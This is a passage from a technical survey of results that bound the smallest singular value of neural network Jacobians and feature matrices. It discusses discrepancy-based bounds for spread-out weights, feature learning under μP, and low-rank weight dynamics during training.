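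Neither approach covers the mean-field scaling. Chen, Cao and colleagues need a large A. In Tsipory and colleagues' theorem, the mean-field scaling makes the typical initial output of order 1/√m, and a term of the loss floor then becomes of order N²m²/(β²λ₀²). Keeping this term small requires β to be at least of order Nm, which contradicts the change-of-measure argument's requirement that m be at least of order βN.

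### Weights that are spread out

An older approach bounds the smallest singular value without comparing the weights to their initial values. In *Diverse Neural Network Learns True Target Functions*, Xie, Liang and Song (2016) prove such a bound for any hidden weights spread evenly enough over the sphere. They consider ReLU networks with output weights of ±1 and inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. The bound applies to their "extended feature matrix", which is the transpose of the Jacobian with respect to the hidden weights.

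The (i, k) entry of (1/m)JJᵀ is x_i · x_k times the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs. For perfectly spread weights, this fraction would equal the probability that a uniformly random neuron is active on both. The difference between the fraction and the probability is the discrepancy of the weights on that pair of inputs. Weyl's inequality then bounds the smallest eigenvalue from below by its ideal value minus the norm of the matrix of errors. Xie and colleagues obtain

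σ_min(J)² ≥ mNγ_N/2 − c mρ(W)

where γ_N is the N-th largest eigenvalue of the kernel on the sphere, and ρ(W) is a sum of terms that grow with the discrepancy. One of them is N L₂(W) log(d)/√d, where L₂(W) is the root mean square discrepancy over random pairs of inputs. It has a closed form:

L₂(W)² = (1/m²) Σ_{j,l} k(w_j, w_l)² − E[k(u, v)²], with k(u, v) = 1/2 − angle(u, v)/(2π)

The expectation is over independent random directions u and v. The formula uses only the weights, so one can evaluate it for a trained network. In high dimension, random directions are nearly orthogonal, so k is close to 1/4. Independent random weights then have L₂ of about 0.43/√m, and weights that all point the same way have L₂ of about 0.43.

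If L₂ is small enough, any weights with a small gradient also have a small loss, since ‖Jᵀr‖ ≥ σ_min(J)‖r‖. Xie and colleagues show that most weights in their feasible set meet this condition when m and d are both at least of order N^b, where b < 1 describes how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay.

These results do not prove that gradient descent keeps the weights spread out. In a small experiment with d = 50, the squared discrepancy after training fell slightly more slowly than 1/m as the width m grew, so training had not destroyed the spread. The concentration step also treats the weights as fixed while the inputs are random, but trained weights depend on the inputs. Using the worst-case discrepancy over all pairs of inputs avoids this problem, but that discrepancy is larger.

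The bound is also loose when only some neurons align. If a tenth of the neurons point in the same direction and the others are random, L₂ is about 0.043 at any width, and the error term can exceed the main term. But the aligned neurons cannot lower the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, because they only add a positive semidefinite matrix to it, so the remaining 90 percent guarantee at least 90 percent of the usual lower bound. A sharper criterion would require only a large enough subset of spread-out neurons. No later work appears to have extended the discrepancy bound to the weights that gradient descent finds.

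### Networks that learn features

The closest later result, from *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has no numerical bound. The paper proves that, in the infinite-width limit, the feature vectors of the training inputs remain linearly independent in every layer after any number of gradient steps. It uses the maximal update parameterization (μP), which scales initial weights and learning rates so that the features in every layer keep changing by a noticeable amount as the width grows. The activation must be smooth, like tanh or SiLU. No two inputs may be orthogonal, and no input may have inner products of equal absolute value with two others.

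The proof tracks how the features change at each step. In each layer after the first, this change is the sum of a part determined by earlier steps and a new Gaussian part, which comes from applying the initial random weights to the change in the layer below. The covariance of the Gaussian part is the matrix of inner products of the changes in the layer below. If some linear combination of the Gaussian parts vanished, the same combination of changes in the layer below would also vanish, and induction over layers and steps rules this out.

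So if the weights stop changing, the residual must be zero. But linear independence means only that the smallest eigenvalue is positive at each step. It could still shrink towards zero during training, so the theorem does not show that training converges or how fast. It also gives no width at which a finite network behaves like the limit.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also measured the smallest eigenvalue of a feature Gram matrix after training. They trained SiLU networks with three hidden layers of 8 to 4,096 neurons for 1,000 steps on ten CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles. Under mean-field scaling, the features changed but the eigenvalue fell as the width grew. Under the standard and tangent-kernel scalings, the eigenvalue stayed large but the features of wide networks hardly changed. Only μP combined a lasting change in the features with a large eigenvalue. With tanh, the eigenvalue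 fell gradually as the width grew. This is consistent with the theorem only if the eigenvalue levels off above zero.

Their Gram matrix is defined from a layer's values before the activation function, so it is not quite ΦΦᵀ. Ten images with 3,072 coordinates each are also normally linearly independent before any training. Tsipory and colleagues also used ten inputs, so neither experiment shows what happens to σ_min(Φ) when N is large and the width is only a few times N.

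Larger studies track the weight matrices instead. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the largest singular values of the weights grow much faster than the others during training, which lowers the effective rank, and that stronger weight decay lowers it further. *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (2026) proves that, with small initial weights and whitened inputs, the first gradient of the input layer has approximate rank at most the number of outputs.

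Low-rank weights do not necessarily make Φ low-rank, because the activation function can raise the rank. If training only adds a low-rank matrix to W₀, the random part of the weights remains in all other directions and can still separate inputs that the learned directions do not distinguish. Ordinary weight decay gradually removes that random part, but in Langevin training the noise replaces it at the same rate.
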